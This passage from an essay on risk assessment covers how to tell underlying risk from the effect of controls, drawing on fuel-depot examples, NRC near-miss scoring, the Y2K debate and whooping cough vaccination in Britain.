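The ratio has to be reported with the residual frequency. Where every route to a spill passes through the same controls, the ratio is 1 divided by their failure probability, however often the controls are needed. A depot with one overfill a century and controls as good as Site A's would also have a ratio of 50, although removing those controls would add only about one spill a century. Multiplying the ratio by the residual frequency gives the underlying risk. At Site A this rose from 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 spills a year, to 0.02 × 50, or 1. At Site B it fell from 0.5 to 0.1. An auditor who has both numbers for both years can see that the underlying risk doubled at Site A and fell by four-fifths at Site B.

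ACRS's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety, warned that analysts usually calculate such measures for single items, although a group can matter when none of its members does individually, as with the two safety lines on the scaffold. If two independent controls each fail 10% of the time, the worth of either one is 10 and the worth of the pair is 100.

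The committee also complained that leaving fires or human error out of a model distorts every ratio calculated from it. Its other complaint was that the cut-offs plants used to label an item important, such as a risk achievement worth above 2 combined with a second measure, had no known relation to the actual risk of damage to the reactor core. A figure of 50 is a reason to examine Site A's controls closely, but there is no natural cut-off below which a control becomes unnecessary.

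The calculation also holds demands constant when the control fails, so it understates the worth of any control that works partly by deterrence.

### Why scores from 1 to 5 cannot be split

Running the same calculation on the ratings already in a register can give the wrong answer. On the national likelihood scale, the residual rating at both depots fell from 5 last year to 4 now, while the rating without controls stayed at 5. A reader comparing the two columns would conclude that the danger had stayed the same and the controls had improved. That is wrong for both sites, and the controls at Site B haven't changed.

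Pickering writes in *Risk matrices* that these grids are commonly used to show the effect of a control, and warns that multiplying band numbers can put risks in the wrong order. For example, in a register that uses the national likelihood bands and scores impact by deaths alone, an event with a 5.1% chance of killing 41 people rates 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, for a score of 12. An event with a 4.9% chance of killing 200 people rates 3 for both, for a score of 9. The second event has the lower score but nearly five times the expected deaths.

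The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Tony Cox. He observed that standards had spread matrices widely, but little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. His mathematical objections include poor resolution, since very different risks can land in the same cell, and ranking errors like the one above. The errors are worst when more likely events tend to be less harmful, which is common, and he argued that a matrix can then be worse than useless. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the theorem behind this, which is that a matrix's ranking agrees with the quantitative ranking only under certain conditions.

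Talbot, a writer on risk management, makes a fair case for matrices. He accepts most of these findings within the limits of the studies, but argues that the studies tested poorly defined matrices without the information people normally use with them. He also thinks many readers misread Cox's article as a case against using matrices at all. A matrix can help people in a workshop start talking and agree on which risks to look at first. Better design also helps. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre for risk communication, presents a matrix whose cells get larger as the risk increases. The UK used this shape in its 2020 risk register. In the centre's study, people using this matrix answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

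That reply supports using a matrix to set priorities, but not to explain a change in the score. Even a scale with regular steps isn't precise enough for that. Ratings on the national likelihood scale behave a little like logarithms, so subtracting them makes more sense than multiplying them, but a drop from 4 to 3 can mean anything from almost no change to nearly a twenty-fivefold fall. To split a fall in the score into its causes, an assessor needs the estimates behind the ratings. If nobody kept them, the assessor can honestly record only the direction in which each factor seems to have moved and the reason for thinking so.

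### How uncertainty carries into the split

Estimates of demands and failure probabilities are often uncertain by a factor of two or more. Nuclear analysts express this uncertainty with an error factor. For the common lognormal distribution, the NRC's glossary defines the error factor as the 95th percentile divided by the median. If the median estimate is 2% and the error factor is 3, the true value has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.7% and 6%.

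Suppose that at each date Site A's demand figure has an error factor of 1.5 and its failure probability has an error factor of 3, and that all four errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared individual uncertainties. The resulting 90% ranges are as follows.

| Site A | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Change in demands | × 2 | × 1.1 to × 3.5 |
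| Change in failure probability | × 0.1 | × 0.02 to × 0.5 |
| Change in spills a year | × 0.2 | × 0.04 to × 1.05 |

The range for the total change only just includes no change, so the assessor cannot be sure that the risk fell. It is still fairly clear that demands went up and the controls got better. These two changes have opposite effects on the risk, so the direction of their sum is less certain than the direction of either one.

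Errors that are the same at both dates matter less. If a handbook value understates a valve's failure probability threefold in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. Risk achievement worth depends on the present failure probability, so such an error still distorts it. With an error factor of 3, Site A's figure of 50 could be anywhere from about 17 to 150, and Site B's figure of 5 could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 15.

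Errors that move two factors at once are the most misleading. Many operators estimate the failure probability by dividing spills by recorded demands. If Site A installed better sensors and began to log overfills it used to miss, its recorded demands could double and its calculated failure probability could halve, even if nothing else at the depot had changed. The two errors cancel when demands are multiplied by failure probability, so checking the number of spills would not reveal them. Before accepting that demands have doubled, an auditor should ask whether the counting method has changed and, if it has, recount both years using the narrower definition.

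## What a record without incidents can show

The number of spills is often the only evidence a register holds about a depot, and at a well-run site it is usually zero. Ten years without a spill shows only that demands on the controls have rarely coincided with control failures. It does not show that the danger is small, although a manager may conclude that it is.

### The highest rate a quiet record allows

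If spills happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of ten years without one is e^(−10r). That chance is 5% when r is about 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3 a year, and smaller at any higher rate. After ten years without a spill, an assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.3 a year, or one spill every three years or so.

Doctors know this calculation as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that the probability of a complication they have not seen in n operations could still be as high as 3/n. They take the rule from the statistician Hanley (1983) and state it for n above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations has shown only that the death rate is probably below 5%.

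A rate of 0.3 spills a year gives a 78% chance of at least one spill in five years, which falls in the top band of the national likelihood scale. The depot would need about 52 years without a spill before its record alone justified a rating of 4, and about 150 to show that the rate was no higher than 0.02 spills a year.

The 0.3 is an upper limit, and entering it in the register as an estimate causes a different error. A new depot with two spill-free years has a limit of 1.5 spills a year, five times that of a depot with ten. A manager who divided the safety budget in proportion to these limits would give the newer site more money only because its record is shorter. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that limits also become too pessimistic when combined. Suppose two independent controls each pass 30 tests without a failure. Each has an upper limit of 10% on its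 failure rate, and multiplying these gives 1% for the pair. If the assessor started with no view about either control, the chance that the pair fails more than 1% of the time is under 1%, whereas a 95% limit should leave a 5% chance.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore advises analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative". They should start from everything they already know about the rate (the prior), then update it with the record. Suppose depots of this type average one spill in fifty years, and the assessor starts with a wide spread of possible rates around that average (an exponential distribution). Ten years without a spill then lower the expected rate by only a sixth, from 0.02 to 0.017 a year. The new estimate is still based mostly on the other depots.

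### Why quiet years cannot separate the two sites

An auditor visits a depot that has gone ten years without a spill. The auditor does not know whether it resembles Site A, which has frequent overfills and reliable controls, or Site B, which has rare overfills and weaker controls. The expected rate at both sites is 0.02 spills a year, so each had an 82% chance of going ten years without one.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 82% divided by 82%, or 1, so an auditor who thought the two explanations equally likely before reading the record should still think so afterwards. A longer record would not help, because fifty years without an incident have a 37% chance at either site and the ratio is again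 1.

The record does rule out some explanations. A depot with one overfill a year and no working controls would have had about one chance in 22,000 of going a decade without an incident. The auditor can therefore reject the combination of frequent overfills and useless controls, but cannot tell whether overfills are rare or the controls are good.

### Counting the demands that the controls stopped

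Site A's controls have had to work more often than Site B's. The expected number of demands over ten years is 10 at Site A, where the controls stop 98% of them, or 9.8 on average. At Site B it is one, and the controls stop 80%, or 0.8 on average. If overfills happen at random, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number.

| Stopped demands in ten years | Chance at Site A | Chance at Site B | Likelihood ratio |
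|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 45% | 8,100 to 1 for B |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.8% | 4 to 1 for B |
| 4 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 3 to 1 for A |
| 6 | 6.8% | 0.016% | 400 to 1 for A |

Six entries in the valve's log can therefore distinguish Site A from Site B when fifty years without a spill cannot. Even an auditor who initially thought Site B was ten times as likely as Site A would, after reading the entries, think Site A was about forty times as likely as Site B.

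The calculation depends on how completely the site records its stopped demands. If operators at either kind of site log only half of them, three logged stops favour Site A by about 20 to 1, whereas three stops in a complete log favour Site B by 4 to 1. An auditor should look for an independent count, such as the tank gauge's own data, before relying on a few entries. The entries also have to be genuine, separate demands. A valve that closes because of a faulty sensor has not prevented a spill, and one storm that overfills six tanks at once is closer to one demand than to six.

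Six stopped demands are much better evidence about the danger than about the controls. They suggest that tanks overfill roughly 0.6 times a year. But a control that fails 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of stopping six demands in a row. The rule of three would give a limit of 50%, which shows why Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to larger numbers. To show from the log alone that the controls fail no more than 2% of the time, the site would need about 150 stopped demands without a failure, which would take about 150 years at one overfill a year.

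### Evidence from outside the log

Periods when a control lapsed can also help distinguish the explanations. If the cut-off valve is out of service for three months, the expected number of spills is 0.25 at Site A and 0.025 at Site B. A single spill would favour Site A by 8 to 1. No spills would favour Site B, but only by 5 to 4, because even Site A would probably have no spills in such a short period. The most useful lapses are those nobody noticed at the time, such as when an annual test finds a valve that has been stuck for months, because the staff were behaving normally throughout. When operators know the valve is out of service, they tend to fill the tanks more slowly and watch the gauges, so a lapse without a spill may only show that they took more care.

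Comparable sites without the control provide more data in less time. Ten depots with no cut-off valve would average ten spills a year in total if their tanks overfilled as often as Site A's, and one if they overfilled as often as Site B's. But really comparable depots are hard to find. A company may have left out the valve because its tanks are small or rarely full, and a low spill rate there would then be weak evidence of what would happen at a busy depot that removed its valve.

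Sometimes an assessor can measure the hazard directly. A river gauge records the water level whether or not the flood wall holds, so an engineer can count the days on which the river would have flooded an unprotected town. At the depot, a level sensor can record how close each delivery came to overfilling the tank. Assessors can take these measurements without waiting for a demand. Ten years of deliveries that stopped well below the limit would favour Site B even if the valve had never closed at either depot.

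### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

A near miss, or precursor, is a demand that came close to causing the feared event. Nuclear regulators study near misses because accidents that damage a reactor core are too rare for anyone to learn much by counting them. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each reported event at an American plant came to damaging the core.

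According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency set up the programme in response to two recommendations. In 1978, a committee reviewing an earlier study of reactor safety recommended that analysts make more use of operating data and analyse potentially significant precursors "as they appear". After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an inquiry into the accident called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry.

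Plants must send the NRC a report when certain things go wrong. In recent years, the Idaho National Laboratory has screened 100 to 200 of these reports a year against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. About 85% meet none of the criteria and get no further review. An analyst reviews each remaining report and often finds, using a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions, that the event posed little risk. The analyst also checks whether other equipment was out of service at the same time, since two minor faults may be serious if they overlap.

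For each remaining event, the analyst adjusts the computer model of that plant's risks to match what happened. If something challenged the plant, such as a power cut, the analyst sets the probability of that challenge to 1 and marks any equipment that failed as failed. The analyst leaves the usual probability of failure for equipment that worked, because it could have failed. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would have ended in core damage. If equipment was faulty but nothing challenged the plant, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

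An event generally qualifies as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor important at one in 10,000 and significant at one in 1,000. One significant precursor, at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, scored 6 in 1,000 without any power cut or similar emergency. Inspections had found leaks and damage in the lid of the reactor vessel, and possible faults in emergency cooling equipment. A record that counted only accidents would have shown nothing unusual at the plant.

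### A windstorm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm damaged all six of the power lines supplying the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically and its two emergency diesel generators took over. About ten hours later, debris began to clog the strainers on the water supply that cooled the generators. Operators bypassed one strainer, and both generators kept running until outside power returned, about 25 hours after it was lost. Nobody was harmed, and NRC inspectors found no violations that were more than minor. *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power*, a slide presentation on the event, records that the plant "operated as designed".

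In *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, Hunter (2021) assessed the event for the NRC, treating the loss of power as certain, the clogged strainer as failed and a fire pump under repair as unavailable. The estimated probability of core damage was 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range of 1 to 20 in 10,000. In the most likely route to core damage, both generators would have failed, followed by both high-pressure cooling systems, and operators would not have restored power within half an hour.

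The score already allowed for portable pumps and generators that American plants had to acquire under a 2012 order. Without them it would have been 7.8 in 1,000, nearly ten times as high. That ratio is the risk achievement worth of the portable equipment during this event. The plant operated as designed, but further failures could have led to a serious accident. A register that recorded only that the plant operated as designed would omit how much it depended on its controls.

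The storm tested only some of the equipment, so the score depends on a model of how the rest would perform. Nobody needed the portable generators that day. Hunter had no established failure rates for them and assumed they fail three times as often as permanently installed ones. If they fail ten times as often instead, the score rises by 57%. If operators are five times as likely to make mistakes when using the equipment, it more than doubles.

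Analysts can apply the lessons of one precursor to sites that have had no such event. NRC (2021) examined how a similar storm would affect eight other plants and found large differences between them, though none needed immediate action. Plants were at much lower risk if operators could bypass a clogged strainer, cool the generators from another source, or run extra generators that needed no outside water. The NRC could not have found these differences from the eight plants' own records, which contained no such event.

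### Reading the precursor count

A falling number of precursors, like a falling risk score, could reflect lower underlying risk or effective controls. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. He concludes from the absence of any rising trend that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. That absence is weak evidence, because the count could also stay level if milder conditions offset worsening equipment, and a statistical test on a few events a year can easily miss a real change.

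The breakdown of the count is more informative than the total. The programme separates precursors that began with a challenge to the plant from those in which equipment was only faulty, which comes close to separating demands from controls. Neither group showed a significant trend over the decade. But generator faults accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, equal to the highest three-year figure since the programme began, so generators, which are an important control, deserve attention even while the total is low. The total also gives every precursor equal weight, although two of the 74 account for about 65% of the combined risk.

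Some events never enter the count because plants do not usually have to report the failure of a system part that has a duplicate. One of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection because there was no report.

### How people interpret a near miss

The NRC treats a narrow escape as a warning. Most people do the opposite, according to a series of experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), they argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from events in which only chance prevented a failure. In their second experiment, two groups saw the same data on failures, but only one group also saw a paragraph about near misses, so the researchers could attribute any difference between the groups' choices to the near misses.

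A later paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. It defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier decisions. The paper also describes the kinds of near miss that lead people to act instead of becoming complacent. According to an article from AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, the research is "unequivocal" that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them.

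If nobody knows how often the controls fail, each demand that ends safely is a little evidence that they work. People go wrong when they overlook what the same event shows about the number of demands, and when they take more comfort from a few escapes than is justified. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that foam debris struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before the strike that doomed Columbia. If those strikes were alike and independent, seven safe outcomes would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with a 35% chance of disaster on the next strike.

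The shuttle Columbia launched during a period when NASA staff reported few near misses. The researcher Peter Madsen found that people at the agency catalogued near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Reports may therefore rise after a safety campaign only because staff report more of the near misses that occur, or fall because they report fewer of them. As with the valve's log, an auditor needs to know the reporting rate before drawing any conclusion about the danger.

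### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

Doctors meet the same problem when they predict risk from past patients. In one project, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern was real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked.

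AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. Early arrival and aggressive treatment together cut their death rate below that of the general population. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients because people could not easily inspect their reasoning. The networks might have learned the same error that the readable model had exposed, along with others that nobody could see.

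The model had estimated residual risk accurately, and the error would have come from using that estimate as underlying risk. Statisticians deal with this by predicting risk under a stated treatment, which serves as the baseline. For example, they might predict a patient's chance of dying without intensive care. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 6% die, and 20% of the remaining asthma patients die. The overall death rate for asthma patients is then 7.4%. If 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, a model trained on outcomes alone will rank asthma as protective. A model that predicts the risk without intensive care should give a figure near 20% for asthma patients.

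That figure is reliable only if the two groups of asthma patients were otherwise alike. Doctors may have kept the mildest cases out of intensive care, in which case 20% is too low for the rest. Analysts try to correct for this by comparing patients who were equally ill on arrival, but they can adjust only for what the hospital recorded. They also need some patients who did not receive intensive care. If every asthma patient had received it, the data would contain no direct evidence of what happens without it, just as a depot whose valve has never lapsed has no record of operating without one.

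### The objection that precautions can claim any quiet period

AIHA's article compares safety precautions, as most people experience them, to snapping your fingers to keep elephants away when there are no elephants. A sceptic can use this comparison to raise a serious objection. The safety manager credits the precautions if nothing happens and asks for more of them if something does, so no outcome counts against them and the claim that they work cannot be tested. People raise the same objection in disputes over episodes such as the Y2K computer bug.

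The objection succeeds against anyone whose only evidence is the quiet period, because the likelihood ratio is 1, but it fails once the manager says what else should be true if the precautions are working. Someone who claims that finger-snapping repels elephants should expect to find elephants where nobody snaps, or to see some approach and turn back. Similarly, a manager who claims that the valve prevents a spill every year should expect about ten closures in ten years. If a complete log shows none, the claim is almost certainly false, because a decade without closures would occur at Site A only about once in 18,000 decades.

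The sceptic's claim can be tested too. If the danger was never real, the valve should have closed rarely or never, and depots without one should have had few spills. Six genuine closures would count heavily against the claim. Before anyone opens the log, each side should write down its predictions, including how many genuine closures would change its mind. Otherwise a manager who finds an empty log can say that the valve made operators more careful, so there were no overfills for it to stop. That may be true, but it is a new claim that needs its own evidence, such as more overfills at depots where operators know they have no valve.

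Deterrence is the hardest case, because a control that works perfectly by deterrence leaves no stopped attempts to count. A guard who keeps every burglar away has an empty logbook, and so does a guard at a building that no burglar wants to enter. To tell the two apart, the assessor needs to look at similar buildings without guards, or at nights when the guard was absent and burglars could have known it. If every similar building has a guard and no guard is ever absent, the assessor can't tell from the record whether the guard deters burglars or none would have come anyway. The assessor should then enter the guard's effect in the register as an assumption, with the reason for believing it, and should not treat further quiet years as confirmation.

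## Cases in which precautions were followed by little or no harm

When a feared disaster does not happen after a costly effort to prevent it, many people conclude that it was never going to happen. Emergency planners call this the preparedness paradox. In NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), the former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem explains that the more people prepare, the less destruction there is, and then everyone wonders why they prepared so much.

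When General Omar Bradley described a "preparedness paradox" to a US congressional subcommittee in 1949, he meant that an army strong enough to be ready might bankrupt the country paying for it. The present meaning spread during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Reuters' *Germany is victim of early COVID-19 success, RKI chief says* (2020), the head of Germany's public health agency complained that the country's success against the first wave had led many people to doubt that the virus was severe, or even that it existed. He called this the "prevention paradox", a term epidemiologists already used for the finding that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low risk.

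Officials can also misuse the idea. The philosopher Markus Gabriel objected that horror forecasts had been used to justify severe restrictions in Germany, and that people then cited the paradox to explain why the forecasts had not come true. He dismissed that explanation as pseudo-scientific in *Das Präventionsparadox-Paradox* (2021). A milder outcome than forecast is not enough to show whether he or the health officials were right, just as ten years without a spill were not enough to distinguish the two depots. That requires a comparison with places where the precautions were weaker or absent.

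Kayyem gives an example from Japan. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami struck two nuclear plants, Fukushima and Onagawa. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre, but its staff had planned for failure and shut it down safely, while Fukushima melted down. The plants may have differed in many ways besides preparation, but the meltdown at least shows that the danger was real. There was no comparable disaster in Kayyem's best example of the preparedness paradox, the year 2000 computer problem. Almost everybody came through it well, including countries that seemed to have done very little to prepare.

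### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer could read "00" as 1900. Calculations of ages, expiry dates and interest would then go wrong, and some machines would reject the date and stop. This bug was unusual because it could affect many systems at once. During the late 1990s, companies and governments searched their software and equipment for such dates and repaired or replaced the affected systems.

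Nobody knows exactly how much Y2K preparations cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites a US Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for American government and business. It also cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion from a research firm and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. The official estimate for Australia was A$12 billion.

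Hundreds of computer faults appeared after midnight on 1 January 2000, most of them trivial. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, lists a video shop in New York State that charged a customer $91,250 for a supposed hundred-year film rental, 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, and a failed repair that stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the worst British case, which took months to discover, a laboratory computer serving nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Some of those at high risk were wrongly told that they needed no further tests.

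*Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that participants at a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000 were told that 80% of failures had been insignificant, 16% had caused brief interruptions and 4% significant ones. It adds that nobody there had seen more disruption than they expected. The true number of faults was probably higher than the official count. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had reported many. The committee's chairman said that some people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems (*Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Deseret News), but embarrassment could hardly have hidden a failure as large as a national power cut.

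### The case that the money was wasted

The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the Y2K threat in print before 2000, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, although it prevented some fairly minor problems and brought some side benefits. His main evidence comes from those who did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Neither did the many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries that had not prepared.

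The US government's Y2K council suggested that less prepared countries were less dependent on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He argues that, if anything, countries with more old mainframe software should have suffered more, because the two-digit dates were mostly in old programs.

Quiggin also thinks governments could have known better by mid-1999. By then, many organisations had started their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. Gartner, a consultancy, had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

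That estimate has a wide margin. By the rule of three, a year with no critical failures is still consistent with an expected number of up to about three. If 35% of failures occurred in 1999, up to about six critical failures could have followed. Even this range assumes that people reported every failure and that failures were independent, but people feared failures that were not independent. A quiet 1999 also reflected the repairs already finished by then, so it was better evidence about how much more work was needed than about whether the earlier work had been necessary.

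Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", which means repairing most systems only after they go wrong. He would still have had engineers check the few systems that had to run without interruption. More than 70% of American companies surveyed had already experienced Y2K faults before the date change, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The government's council took this as a sign that firms could easily fix most faults, which Quiggin points out is an argument for waiting until they occur.

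Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' lopsided incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for the savings but could face blame, or a lawsuit, if anything broke, while one who paid for a full programme could credit it if little went wrong in January. This explains how organisations could have overspent, but not by how much. To show that, Quiggin has to assume that Italy and the small firms fairly represent what would have happened without repairs.

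### Repairs that protected the unprepared

An article in The Conversation replies that software companies sent their corrections to customers all over the world, so people who did not prepare benefited from the work of those who did. An Italian office running a corrected version of an American program therefore had the control. This is spillover, in which one party's precaution changes another's risk. Spillover can make a precaution look useless because the supposedly unprotected group is safe too.

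Several accounts describe how the protection reached other countries. Umpleby was most surprised to learn that multinational companies had started work early in every country where they operated, repairing their own equipment and helping their local suppliers. When Italy's coordinator finally began to ask the main utilities about their systems, they told him the problem was already fixed. The companies had apparently never told the government. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power networks and pipelines, so a correction by one of them could help utilities in many countries. Engineers who had started early also published lists of vulnerable equipment, so late starters could go straight to it.

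Late repairs were also cheaper. Thomas says that repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but eventually only a few pennies, because automated tools had improved so much. He also quotes estimates from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999. That was $97 per telephone line, with telephone lines serving as a rough measure of the number of computer systems. The United States spent about $195 per telephone line and Venezuela $38. Comparing Italy with the United States therefore compares a smaller, later programme with a larger one, and provides little evidence about the effect of having no programme.

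Software repairs were not the only reason there was little disruption in January. The Senate committee found that utilities in countries that had started very late often switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty overnight. Some organisations set their clocks back. Many factories had shut down equipment for the holiday, and Umpleby mentions one report that electricity consumption was only a third of normal. When some power equipment failed, other plants had plenty of spare capacity. The same failures could have done more harm on a busy working day.

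Quiggin answers the spillover argument by saying that, according to the official account, somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices, which nobody could do for Italy from abroad. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy if relying on other people's work was so effective.

His first point weakens the official account of embedded devices more than the case for spillover in general. A software patch or a list of faulty models works in any country, even if checking every lift in Sydney does nothing for the lifts in Milan. His second point is a good argument for one country to spend less, but if every country had done so, nobody would have written the patches or compiled the lists.

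### Tests with the clocks moved forward

Before 2000, engineers could see what an unrepaired system would do by setting its clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watching the date change. This test directly measures the risk without the repair, and spillover cannot distort it because nobody has yet corrected the machine being tested.

Some Y2K tests had alarming results. When Chrysler moved the clocks forward at one of its assembly plants in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear reactor's computers shut it down when its operator tried the same test in 1998. Thomas, who reports both cases, led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte and so had a professional stake in the matter. He adds that the British military found a fault that would have prevented its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. There were also problems when credit cards with an expiry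 date in 2000 began to circulate, because about 10% of the terminals that Visa's customers used could not handle them.

Other results suggest that the danger was narrow. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those had a fault, or about three controllers in the whole company. Finding the three was still worthwhile, because Kraft regarded every controller as critical, given that a production line that might be undercooking food has to stop. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts had predicted that 2 to 3% of embedded chips across American industry would fail. According to the Senate committee, testing by the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

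Those dramatic examples come from people who had reason to publicise them, and nobody tested a random sample of the world's systems. The examples show that serious faults existed, but not how common they were. The tests also found faults that a paper check missed. *Managing ICT Risk*, the National Academies' study of the US Air Force, reports that in a trial at an American air base in May 1999, systems that suppliers or staff had declared compliant still behaved abnormally.

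The same study is some of the best evidence for Quiggin's side. Senior officers would accept no risk, so staff spent months checking refrigerators, sprinklers and a Toyota Land Cruiser. One manager spent days answering questions about the lowest-priority systems, whose users would have managed with pencil and paper. Technical staff tried to rank the systems by danger, but practically every system received the same scrutiny.

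### How much of the dispute the evidence settles

The tests show that the bug was real and that some repairs prevented serious failures. A reactor that shuts down when its clock reaches 2000 needs repair, regardless of what happened in Italy. The evidence also shows that engineers had greatly exaggerated the danger from embedded chips, and that at least some organisations wasted effort by treating every device alike.

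This doesn't settle what share of the Y2K spending was necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) claimed that the problem, left alone, would have significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world, and the Senate committee judged the whole expenditure necessary. Both had spent at least the previous year urging people to act. Neither they nor Quiggin could point to a large group of organisations that had received no help. Quiggin complains that the Australian government never carried out a proper evaluation, and that omission now matters more than any argument about Italy. A team working in 2000 could have asked which repairs corrected a fault that would have stopped something important, and what each repair had cost.

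Quiggin and Thomas disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin would have repaired critical systems vigorously, and Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat. They disagree mostly about ordinary systems, such as office computers and payrolls. For those, the experience of small firms supports repairing them only after they fail, provided that someone else has already produced the fix.

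### Whooping cough vaccination in Britain

Withdrawing a precaution and watching what happens gives more direct evidence. British parents in effect did this in the 1970s with a vaccine against a dangerous childhood disease, though nobody would run such a test deliberately.

Whooping cough is a bacterial infection that can kill young babies. Britain began vaccinating children against it nationally in the 1950s, when doctors in England and Wales reported more than 100,000 cases in a typical year. By the early 1970s, about 80% of children were receiving the vaccine and the disease had become much less common. In 1974, doctors at a London hospital linked the vaccine to neurological illness in 36 children. Their report received heavy publicity, some doctors turned against the vaccine and uptake collapsed.

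| Period, England and Wales | Children vaccinated | Reported cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before national vaccination | Few | More than 100,000 |
| 1971, an epidemic year | About 80% | About 17,000 |
| 1972, a quiet year | About 80% | About 2,000 |
| 1978, an epidemic year | About 30% | About 65,000 |
| Early 1990s | More than 90% | A few thousand |

Whooping cough comes in waves every three or four years, so it is fairer to compare one epidemic year with another. Cases rose about fourfold between the epidemic years 1971 and 1978. The rise from 1972 to 1978 was thirtyfold, but 1972 was a low point between epidemics. Another large epidemic followed in 1982. Vaccine uptake then recovered, and cases fell again.

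Doctors may have reported more cases of whooping cough in the late 1970s because the disease was in the news, but any explanation other than vaccine uptake has to account for the later fall in cases as well as the rise. Improved nutrition and medical care had also greatly reduced deaths from the disease before the vaccine arrived, and some doctors in the 1970s thought the vaccine had added little. But living conditions did not collapse in 1975 and recover in the 1980s, as vaccine uptake did.

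*Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control* (Gangarosa and colleagues, 1998) compared countries where campaigns against the whooping cough vaccine had disrupted vaccination, including Britain, Japan and Sweden, with countries that had kept coverage high, such as Hungary, Poland and the United States. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common where coverage had stayed high. Differences in how countries diagnose and count the disease could produce part of such a gap. They are a weaker explanation for the rise within Japan, from about 400 cases and no deaths in 1974 to about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979, after most parents had stopped having their babies vaccinated.

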